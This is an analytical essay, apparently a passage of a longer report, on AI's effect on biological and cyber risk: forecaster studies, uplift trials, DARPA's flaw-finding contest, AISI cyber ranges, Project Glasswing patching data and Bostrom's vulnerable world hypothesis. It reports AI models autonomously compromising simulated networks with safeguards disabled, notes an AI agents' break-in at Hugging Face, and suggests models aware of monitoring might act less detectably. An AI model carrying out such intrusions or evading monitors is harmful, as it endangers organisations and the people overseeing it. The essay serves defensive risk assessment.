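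Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates deaths from epidemics started by a lone attacker or a very small group. His model multiplies six quantities, including the number of people with the skill and the intent, the share of attacks that grow into an epidemic, and the deaths per epidemic. If AI systems enabled many more science graduates to produce a virus and also helped them plan, he estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

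All of that sevenfold increase comes from a higher likelihood of attack. Righetti puts the toll of an epidemic at 2.5 million and the share of attacks that take off at about 20%, with or without AI. Keeping these constant is reasonable for his purpose of converting AI test results into risk estimates. If better vaccines halved every toll, the two totals would be about 1,000 and 7,000, and AI would still multiply the risk by seven. But his range for the toll of a single epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million, a hundredfold spread that is far wider than the effect he attributes to AI. Part of that spread presumably reflects uncertainty about how well people would respond. Asking forecasters to estimate the toll with and without a vaccine in the first hundred days would address the severity question directly.

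### How far to trust the forecasters

Nobody can check these forecasts soon. The chance that 2028 passes without an epidemic is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if the true risk is 1.5%, so a year without one would be little help in distinguishing between the two estimates.

Most participants in the 2025 study thought that no AI would match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's model o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecast is right, the risk was already 1.5% before the study came out, unless safeguards had lowered it. But people who misjudged the date of this achievement by at least five years may also have misjudged how it would affect the risk.

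The institute's follow-up found the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed with only the internet and 27% with AI as well. The actual success rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

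The same people also forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the forecasters learned the trial's result, the median fell to 0.2% and the answers moved closer together. Parry and colleagues had also shown them each other's forecasts, which can produce agreement without making anyone more accurate.

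This follow-up varied how much AI helps an attacker but did not vary the strength of defences. Respondents expected the chance of an outbreak to rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They were not asked how that chance would change if governments screened DNA orders, or how many people would die if governments had vaccines ready.

The forecasts are therefore most useful as evidence of what experts believe about safeguards. The experts expected two fairly ordinary measures to undo most of the added danger, which is a reason to take the measures seriously. The nine-tenths figure deserves much less weight, because it compares medians that each come from a wide spread of opinions, and because the experts had no AI-assisted epidemic, with or without screening, to learn from.

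### What novice trials measure

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial that surprised the forecasters. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Both groups had eight weeks for a series of tasks related to rebuilding a virus. Based on the completion percentages, about five people without AI and four with it completed the three main tasks. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out that AI modestly helped or hindered people, and the models are now more than a year old.

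Trials of computer-based work have had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI models let people with limited training in biology perform at or above the level of experts. Both results can be true, because someone can answer a question about an experiment correctly and still fail to carry out the experiment.

Comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet is the right way to measure marginal risk. But a trial of this kind deliberately removes many of the defences an attacker would face, so it comes close to measuring inherent risk. Active Site gave its participants all the materials they needed, so no supplier could refuse an order. Some of the models had no safeguards, and the police were not looking for the participants.

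The trial also covers only laboratory work, so its result does not depend on vaccines, hospitals or how quickly doctors would recognise an outbreak. A higher success rate among novices would mean that more people could make a pathogen. It would make an attack more severe only if AI also helped them make a more dangerous pathogen, which the trial did not test.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) therefore calls for researchers to analyse the whole chain of events leading to harm, not just an AI model's capabilities. The same experimental method could cover more of that chain. Researchers could give AI to half of a group of public health teams, show every team the first records of a simulated outbreak, and measure how many days each took to identify it. This would produce an estimate of how much AI helps defenders, which an analyst could use in a model of how an epidemic grows.

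### A contest in finding and fixing software flaws

Software defences are easier to test than defences against epidemics, because researchers can build a real target and let people defend it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws in real programs totalling about 54 million lines of code. In the final, which ended in August 2025, the seven teams together found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA staff.

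Published percentages for the final differ. Axios reported that the teams found 77% and patched 61%, which are shares of the 70. DARPA's announcement of the results gives 86% and 68%, which fit a total of 63. ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the contest, gives that number of challenges in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The DARPA announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams identified, but they patched 43 of the 54 they identified, which is 80%. So once a system had found a planted flaw, some team usually fixed it.

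The average patch took 45 minutes. The average successful task cost about $152, but that includes tasks where a team proved that a flaw existed as well as those where it patched one. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the finalists spent about $359,000 in total on computing and AI models. That is about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. But seven teams were working on the same code, so a single defender could presumably have done much of the work for less.

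The systems had improved greatly in the year since the semifinal in August 2024, when they found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, U = A × (1 − D/N), shows what this improvement might mean for security. In an example with 100 flaws that attackers and defenders find independently, the attacker's tools could be as good as the semifinal systems, or they could match the defender's.

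| Defender's tools | Flaws patched | Usable by an attacker who finds 37 | Usable by an attacker with the same tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 semifinal | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| 2025 final | 68 | 12 | 28 |

An attacker would have fewer than half as many usable flaws as before if only defenders had the better tools, but just as many if both sides had them. Defenders would therefore gain only by getting the tools first or using them more. The contest could not test either advantage because it had no attackers. The comparison is also rough, since the organisers planted different flaws in the two rounds.

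The organisers know how many flaws they planted, so they can measure what share the teams found, but planted flaws may be unusually easy to find or fix. The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, though it is unknown what share of the real flaws this was. These results suggest some unevenness between programming languages. Twelve of the real flaws were in Java programs and six were in C programs, and all 11 patches that the teams wrote for real flaws were for Java.

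DARPA then paid the finalists to try their systems on important software outside the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 flaws in that software by March 2026, so the method also finds flaws that were not planted for a test.

The contest is strong evidence that AI can supply the knowledge defenders need and make countermeasures quickly. It gives no evidence on delivery, because a patch counted as soon as it worked in the contest's test environment. Real patching rates can be much lower.

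### Networks with nobody on guard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and measures how far an AI model can get in attacking them. One range, The Last Ones, involves 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, which simulates industrial equipment, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that three of ten attempts on that range succeeded in a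 later test.

AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that companies often have. Models were also not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI planned to build ranges with monitoring and with people or systems that respond during an attack.

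By December AISI had done part of this. With the security firm SpecterOps, it built a new range, Zero Energy, which represents a company with sensitive research and much stronger security. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. AISI had planted a route to success in The Last Ones, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy. Even so, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the result for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12 out of 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

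The hardened network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time but never stopped its successors. Describing a network as "well defended" is therefore incomplete without the date of the attacker's tools. The National Cyber Security Centre seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

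Zero Energy was still an easier target than a real company in some ways. Its computers ran automatic protection, but no security team was watching, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards and turned off one important Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In other ways the simulation may have been harder to attack than a real company, since it had no careless staff or forgotten old machines. AISI did not try pairing the models with a human expert, which might have made the attacks more successful.

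The lack of a security team matters because the attacks were slow, with a median run time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If, for illustration, a security team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, a 42.6-hour run would escape notice about 1% of the time and a 15.4-hour run about 20% of the time. Without a team, both models succeed every time, so the test shows almost none of this difference. A model with information that someone was watching might also act in ways that are harder to notice, which would lower the hourly chance of detection below 10%.

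### The same networks with defenders added

AISI has not yet published results from a range with active defenders, but Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, most of them at security companies, ran such a test in early 2026 (*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 2026). They first tested an AI attacker against a set of simulated networks, then repeated the attacks with AI defenders present. The defenders could strengthen the machines, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. Because the networks stayed the same, the difference between the two results comes from the defence or from chance variation between runs.

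| Network | Attacker's success without defenders | With the most successful AI defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All targets | None |
| 30 machines | All targets | None |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines | None |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 machines, and three times as slowly |

This experiment comes closest to testing how defender capability affects severity, and the effect is very large. But a defender that knows the network and can change any machine on it has advantages that many real security teams lack. The sessions on the first two networks also lasted only 60 minutes, so a defence that delayed the attacker for an hour would look the same as one that stopped it permanently. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours for Zero Energy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted captured targets and machines, so an over-cautious defender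 could score perfectly by blocking the staff along with the attacker, even though a real company has to keep working.

In the company exercise, a smaller defensive model, made by the employer of several of the researchers, noticed the attacker ten times as fast as the leading model did. It then failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defence. Early detection did not help in this case because the defender could not act on it.

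Other tests of AI as a defender are less encouraging. The security firm Simbian asked 11 models to find the traces of attacks in realistic computer records. Security Today (2026) reported that the best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker behaviour, and that none reached the firm's pass mark. This is compatible with the results from the simulated networks, where defenders didn't have to recognise an attack from its traces because they could close weak points before the attacker reached them.

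With so few tests, it is hard to know which result is typical. In June 2026, Epoch AI collected about fifteen measures of AI's cybersecurity abilities and found only one that explicitly concerned defence. Researchers therefore have a good record of how quickly attacks are improving but almost none for defence. Anyone who extrapolates from the published scores will tend to see a growing danger, even if defenders are keeping up.

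Even the tests with defenders record only how many machines an attacker took over, not how severe the damage would be. Cutting the number from 11 to six might prevent most of the damage if the remaining six are office computers, or almost none if they hold a company's only backups. To estimate severity, a test would have to continue after the break-in, while the company tries to restore its files, and measure how many days it takes to reopen.

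## Software security since AI began finding flaws at scale

In 2026 AI models became good enough at finding software flaws to help both attackers and defenders. This has produced the best record so far of how defences cope with real software, attackers and delays. However, most published figures count flaws rather than measure damage.

### Giving defenders the model first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company believed that such models could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that other developers would soon have similar ones. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also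 committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Some of the flaws the model found were very old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Developers have since fixed both. The flaws were there before any AI model looked for them, so a jump in known flaws does not mean software has become worse.

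Anthropic chose partners whose software many other people use. When Mozilla fixes its Firefox browser, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who have never heard of the model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. By 22 May, according to an update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. ("Serious" here means rated high or critical. The industry calls this rating "severity", but it grades the flaw and not the expected loss from an attack.)

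Anthropic then widened access in stages. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 organisations would join the original 50 or so. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer of the usual blocks on cybersecurity work.

OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, relaxes some restrictions for vetted security professionals. In June OpenAI announced Project Daybreak, in which it works with partners to fix flaws in widely used software. Both companies therefore control who gets the strongest tools, and a small organisation outside the programmes benefits mainly when its suppliers send it a patch.

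### From a discovery to a fix

Companies that maintain their own products are fixing far more flaws than before. Microsoft fixed around 100 a month in 2025, nearly 1,000 in September 2026 and more than 1,400 in October. The October figure exceeds the 1,261 it fixed in all of 2020, the previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total to more than 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft credits AI for the increase. In October and November, it knew of only one flaw in each month's batch that attackers were already exploiting.

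A fourteenfold increase in fixes may not give users fourteen times as much work. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points out that suppliers are fixing more flaws in each update but not sending updates more often, so the daily burden of patching may stay fairly steady. This is probably right for someone with one laptop, who installs all 1,400 fixes with a single restart. But a company that first tests each update against its own software has more possible problems to check for, and security experts have warned that the large batches are straining corporate teams.

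Progress is much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scans open-source projects itself and publishes a ledger of what it finds. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the ledger as of 2 November, based on an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
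| Anthropic's models find a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Anthropic lists it in the ledger | 7,349 |
| It remains after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries | 5,276 |
| Anthropic has reported it to the maintainers | About 5,080 |
| The ledger marks it as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, based on the 629 fixes that KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found listed on Anthropic's own dashboard. That count includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic's report. Without this broader count, the share appears to be about 4%.

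The 12% share is low partly because of timing. September figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) imply that Anthropic had reported only about 2,300 flaws by then, so more than half of the reports were under two months old in November. If all 629 fixes were for the older reports, 27% of those would have been fixed. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products, so it is a poor measure of Project Glasswing as a whole.

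Maintainers still have a backlog of reported flaws to fix. By May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic explained that most reports were still within the usual 90-day period for preparing a fix. That period has since passed for the reports it made in spring. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that between early September and early November, Anthropic's total of possible flaws rose by 11,813, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and has been openly sceptical of the project, but these numbers come from Anthropic.

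The number of duplicates rose from two to about 1,670 in the same two months. VulnCheck attributes this to delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix the flaw first. If so, the ledger understates how many flaws have been fixed, and different searchers often find the same ones. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap helps the defender only once the fix is in place. Until then, it suggests that an attacker with a similar tool could find the flaw too.

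Human review is the main bottleneck. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but that its staff and contractors had been able to review only about 6,000. The company now offers maintainers a scanner they can run on request, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for all its findings. This gets warnings to maintainers sooner but leaves them to do the checking.

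Checking takes time because many reports are wrong or exaggerated. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that many products use to transfer data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed or began to assess, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided. This is far worse than the 94.2% accuracy Anthropic reports for findings checked by outside firms. Both figures could be correct, since the firms checked only about a sixth of all findings, and curl is a single, unusually well-examined program. KIberblick runs a small scanning service that checks every finding before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed the problems in 80% of its 120 reports.

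AI can also write the fixes, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested two leading models from the first half of 2026 on repairing six complicated real flaws. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program worked. Some passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place, and DARPA's contest might have counted such patches as successes. The six cases were deliberately hard, so they don't show how well AI repairs routine flaws, and newer models may do better. Businesses used Anthropic's scanning and repair tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in the first three weeks it was offered to them.

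### From a fix to an installed patch

A fix protects a machine only after its owner installs it. The credit rating agency Moody's found that owners took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws published over the previous two years, so they show how quickly owners patched before the large increase in new fixes. Owners may have become faster or slower since.

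Attackers are often quicker than this, though estimates of their speed vary widely. The security firm Rapid7 found that attackers exploited serious flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026, according to Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*. Another Rapid7 figure appears in the title of Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. For the first half of the year, Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, puts the median time from publication to known exploitation at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, finds a median of 272 days for 1,656 flaws on a US government list that goes back several years. These estimates are too far apart to be explained by a change over a few months, so the differences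 probably come mostly from which flaws each source counts.

The difference affects how much it would help to patch faster. The table assumes that a patch is available on the day the flaw becomes public and that owners install it at a constant rate.

| First attack after publication | Still unpatched if the median is 87 days | Still unpatched if the median is 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 98% | 86% |
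| 7 days | 95% | 71% |
| 80 days | 53% | 2% |
| 272 days | 11% | Almost none |

Cutting the median from 87 days to 14 would prevent little of the harm from an attack on the third day but nearly all of the harm from one on the eightieth. It would not help with flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. In the first half of 2026, attackers were using 23% of newly exploited flaws on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. Owners also need defences that work without a patch, such as limiting what each account can do, keeping backups offline and watching for intruders.

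A median also does not show how slow the slowest owners are. Moody's considers organisations with weak patching practices most at risk, particularly those with large networks, which give attackers more ways in. It also expects small and medium-sized companies to become more attractive targets as AI makes each attack cheaper. If a firm would pay a $20,000 ransom, an attacker would lose money on an attack that costs $50,000 to prepare but profit from one that costs $500.

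Hospitals and small public bodies have the same problem, although the patching figures do not separate them from other owners. A hospital may be unable to restart a scanner during the day, or have to wait for the manufacturer to approve software changes. A small council may have one person looking after all its computers. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Better AI tools for finding flaws would not have helped those hospitals, because a fix was already available.

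### How long the head start lasts

The adaptation buffer that defenders gain from a restricted model ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model with the same abilities arrives.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used an index of general capability, so the gap in hacking ability could differ. The UK AI Security Institute has compared cyber abilities directly and puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to the Moody's report that Poireault describes. Criminals who want to run a model on their own desktop have to wait longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a single high-end gaming card matched the leading models of six to twelve months before.

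With an average lag of four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match its hacking skill between early August and early November 2026. The head start over them at that level may therefore be over. However, an average lag cannot date the arrival of a particular ability, and Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of other models at hacking. Each stronger model, such as OpenAI's Astra, also begins a new head start.

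The patching figures allow a rough estimate of what defenders can do in that time. The estimate assumes that the model finds a flaw on its first day, the maintainers take two weeks to fix it (Anthropic's average for serious flaws in May), and owners then take a median of 107 days to install the patch (Moody's figure for flaws that attackers are not known to be using).

| Wait before anyone reports the flaw | Protected after four months | Protected after seven months |
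|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 72% |
| Three months | 11% | 51% |

If a finding waits three months for review, most of a four-month head start is lost. Reviewing findings faster would therefore protect more machines than finding more flaws that join the same queue. Even if defenders managed the head start perfectly, half of these machines would still be unprotected after four months, unless owners installed patches faster than they did before 2026.

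Attackers face limits besides access to a model. Moody's lists high computing costs as one, though its analysts expect them to be temporary. Moody's found no public record of criminals or governments running an autonomous attack on the scale of the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July.

### More known flaws, but few more exploited ones

By mid-November, the organisations that assign identifiers to software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) attributes the count to VulnCheck, which believes that researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. By the middle of the year, however, Garrity could trace only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, presumably because many people do not say how they found a flaw.

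In the first half of 2026, Garrity counted 495 flaws that attackers were newly known to have exploited, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws rose by 45%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws was 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Based on the two growth rates, it was about 1.8% in the second half of 2025.

AI has uncovered tens of thousands of flaws, but attackers have exploited hardly more flaws than before. An optimist can read this as a sign that defenders are coping. Of the 1,061 flaws traced to AI, attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%), so these flaws do not seem unusually dangerous.

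A pessimist can reply that what matters is the number of flaws exploited, not the share. If the share stayed at 1.4%, the number would rise from 700 in a year with 50,000 new flaws to 1,400 in a year with 100,000. The share has fallen, so exploitation has grown much less than this, but it has still grown. The fall is also weaker evidence of good defence than it looks.

The main problem is that the ratio compares exploited flaws of any age with flaws published in the same six months, though attackers may take a long time to use a flaw. In Heaton's data, 47% of exploited flaws were more than a year old when someone first confirmed an attack. When the number of published flaws jumps, the number of exploited flaws therefore rises only later.

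In a hypothetical example, attackers eventually exploit 2% of all flaws, 1% in the six-month period when the flaws are published and 1% in the next six months. The number of flaws published then doubles, but neither attackers nor defenders change.

| Half-year | Flaws published | Exploited, newly published | Exploited, older | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 20,000 | 200 | 200 | 2% |
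| First after the jump | 40,000 | 400 | 200 | 1.5% |
| Second after the jump | 40,000 | 400 | 400 | 2% |

The ratio falls by a quarter and then recovers, even though each flaw is as likely to be exploited as before. The real ratio also fell by about a quarter between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Delay could explain that whole fall, but this doesn't prove that it does.

Garrity's count of early exploitation avoids this problem, because it gives every flaw the same 31 days. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. This is the best evidence that attackers have not yet taken advantage of the surge. (The figure of 1% that CyberScoop reported for 2025 is another measure again. It covers 422 of that year's own flaws, so comparing it with 1.4% would wrongly suggest a rise.)

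A flat number of exploited flaws may mean that attackers do not need more, rather than that defence has improved. If a criminal group has the staff to rob 50 companies a month and one flaw gets it into all of them, a second flaw adds nothing. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that real attacks concentrate on a small number of high-impact flaws. AI could also relieve the shortage of staff, and the number of victims could then rise even if the number of exploited flaws did not.

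The figures also stop at the end of June, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before similar open-weight models were expected, given the estimated lag. They therefore cover a period when most attackers lacked the best tools. Many more people should have models of that strength in the first half of 2027. If exploitation stays flat then, the case that defenders are coping will be much stronger.

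### What loss data would decide

Counts of exploited flaws mainly indicate how often attacks are possible. An attack's severity depends on how many organisations the attackers reach and how quickly each recovers. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) makes the related point that security teams need to know about exposure and the effect on the business as well as a flaw's official score.

Two invented futures have the same number of exploited flaws but very different losses:

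| | Flaws exploited | Organisations hit per flaw | Loss per organisation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 400 | 100 | $1 million | $40 billion |
| This year, defenders coping | 440 | 80 | $0.8 million | $28 billion |
| This year, defenders falling behind | 440 | 130 | $1.2 million | $69 billion |

Existing loss estimates are too rough to tell these apart. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year and calls it challenging to estimate. If the true figure could be $100 billion higher or lower, a 10% change in a year would be undetectable. It is also hard to tell which losses AI caused. Rapid7 saw signs of AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, but victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the attacker's code, even when they can see which files are missing.

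A useful record would cover the same kinds of organisation before and after April 2026. For each attack, it would list the flaw that let the attackers in, whether a patch was available and installed, the number of days before normal work resumed, and the total cost. Insurers have some of this information from claims, and regulators could collect more through compulsory incident reports. Insurance data alone would probably understate the harm, because insurers often require basic security measures and many small public bodies are uninsured.

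If defenders are coping, total losses should stay level or fall even as attackers get better models, and the loss per attack should fall among organisations that have improved their defences. If losses fall for large companies but rise for hospitals and councils, the benefits of AI-assisted defence are not reaching everyone, and an average would hide the difference. Comparing patched and unpatched organisations that faced the same attack in the same week would come closest to isolating the effect of defence, because the attackers and their tools would be the same. The analysis would have to allow for the possibility that organisations that patch quickly also have better backups.

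A few quiet years would still be weak evidence about the worst attacks. WannaCry used one main flaw to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers within days, and one such attack could cause greater losses than hundreds of ordinary exploited flaws combined.

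## Dangers for which no defence is known

Some of the dangers that worry people most have never happened, and nobody has a countermeasure known to work against them. Assessors therefore have to rely on arguments about what a defence would need to do. Cyberattacks are different because companies recover from them every week, so a record of losses could show whether their defences are improving.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

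In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis applies only while the world stays in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals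 and small groups from breaking the law, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

Nuclear weapons are his main example. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if glass, metal and a battery had been enough. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world today, and police would have to stop nearly all of them. He describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

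| Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Nuclear bombs made from common materials |
| Powerful states gain from using a weapon | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer |
| Many people each do a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| An accident that nobody foresees | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

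Bostrom suggests that halving the number of willing attackers might cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. Suppose there are 100,000 willing attackers, and the number needed could be anywhere from 1 to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the willing attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed is above 50,000, which has a probability of 6%. A defence that halved the damage from each attack would double the number of attacks needed, so it too would lower the chance of devastation by only 6%, though it might save many lives.

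Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Does the hypothesis hold defence fixed?

Whether a technology devastates civilisation depends on what people have already invented. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* therefore argues that one ball can change the colour of another, whereas the simple version of the metaphor gives each ball a fixed colour. An engineered virus might be a black ball in a world without good vaccines or protective equipment, but a grey one in a world with them.

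This is a fair criticism of the metaphor but not of the whole paper. Bostrom says a period of vulnerability begins when someone discovers the dangerous technology, and can end when people can affordably stop it from causing unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable. He also recommends developing protective technologies first, but says this won't solve cases where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon.

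The essay also argues for faster invention on many fronts. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has a 50% chance of coming before the black ball. If they draw two handfuls of five, the antidote has a 28% chance of coming in an earlier handful than the black ball and a 44% chance of coming in the same one. If drawing both together counts as safe, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 50% to 72%.

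A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected that discovering a protective technology doesn't mean people have deployed it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while defenders may need protection everywhere and all the time. So when the dangerous ball and the protective ball are drawn in the same handful, attackers and defenders are in a race. If defenders win half of those races, the chance of safety is 28% plus 22%, or 50%, which is no better than when balls are drawn one at a time.

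The essay's author replied that the deciding factor is relative cost. A virus that costs $5 per infection might require a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. On this definition, an antidote is a technology powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball even if both arrive at once. The definition rescues the argument only by assuming that the defence is sufficient, which is what an assessor needs to find out. A cheap vaccine can also take months to manufacture.

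There is little reason to assume that every black ball has an antidote. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treats an antidote as almost certain because beneficial inventions vastly outnumber black balls, but inventions that have nothing to do with viruses will not stop a virus, however many there are. Even if Deutsch is right that enough knowledge can achieve any defence the laws of physics allow, those laws may allow no defence against some dangers.

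*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the offence-defence balance, which usually concerns two particular states and a particular territory. It is responding to some optimists' point that these deaths show no clear long-run trend, although weapons have changed enormously. Deaths could also stay level because stronger weapons make countries more reluctant to fight.

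Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, suggests asking how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, bioengineering plausibly lets smaller groups cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost. He sees no reason for defence to keep pace automatically, because new threats often require a whole society to respond, and it can respond only as fast as its institutions allow.

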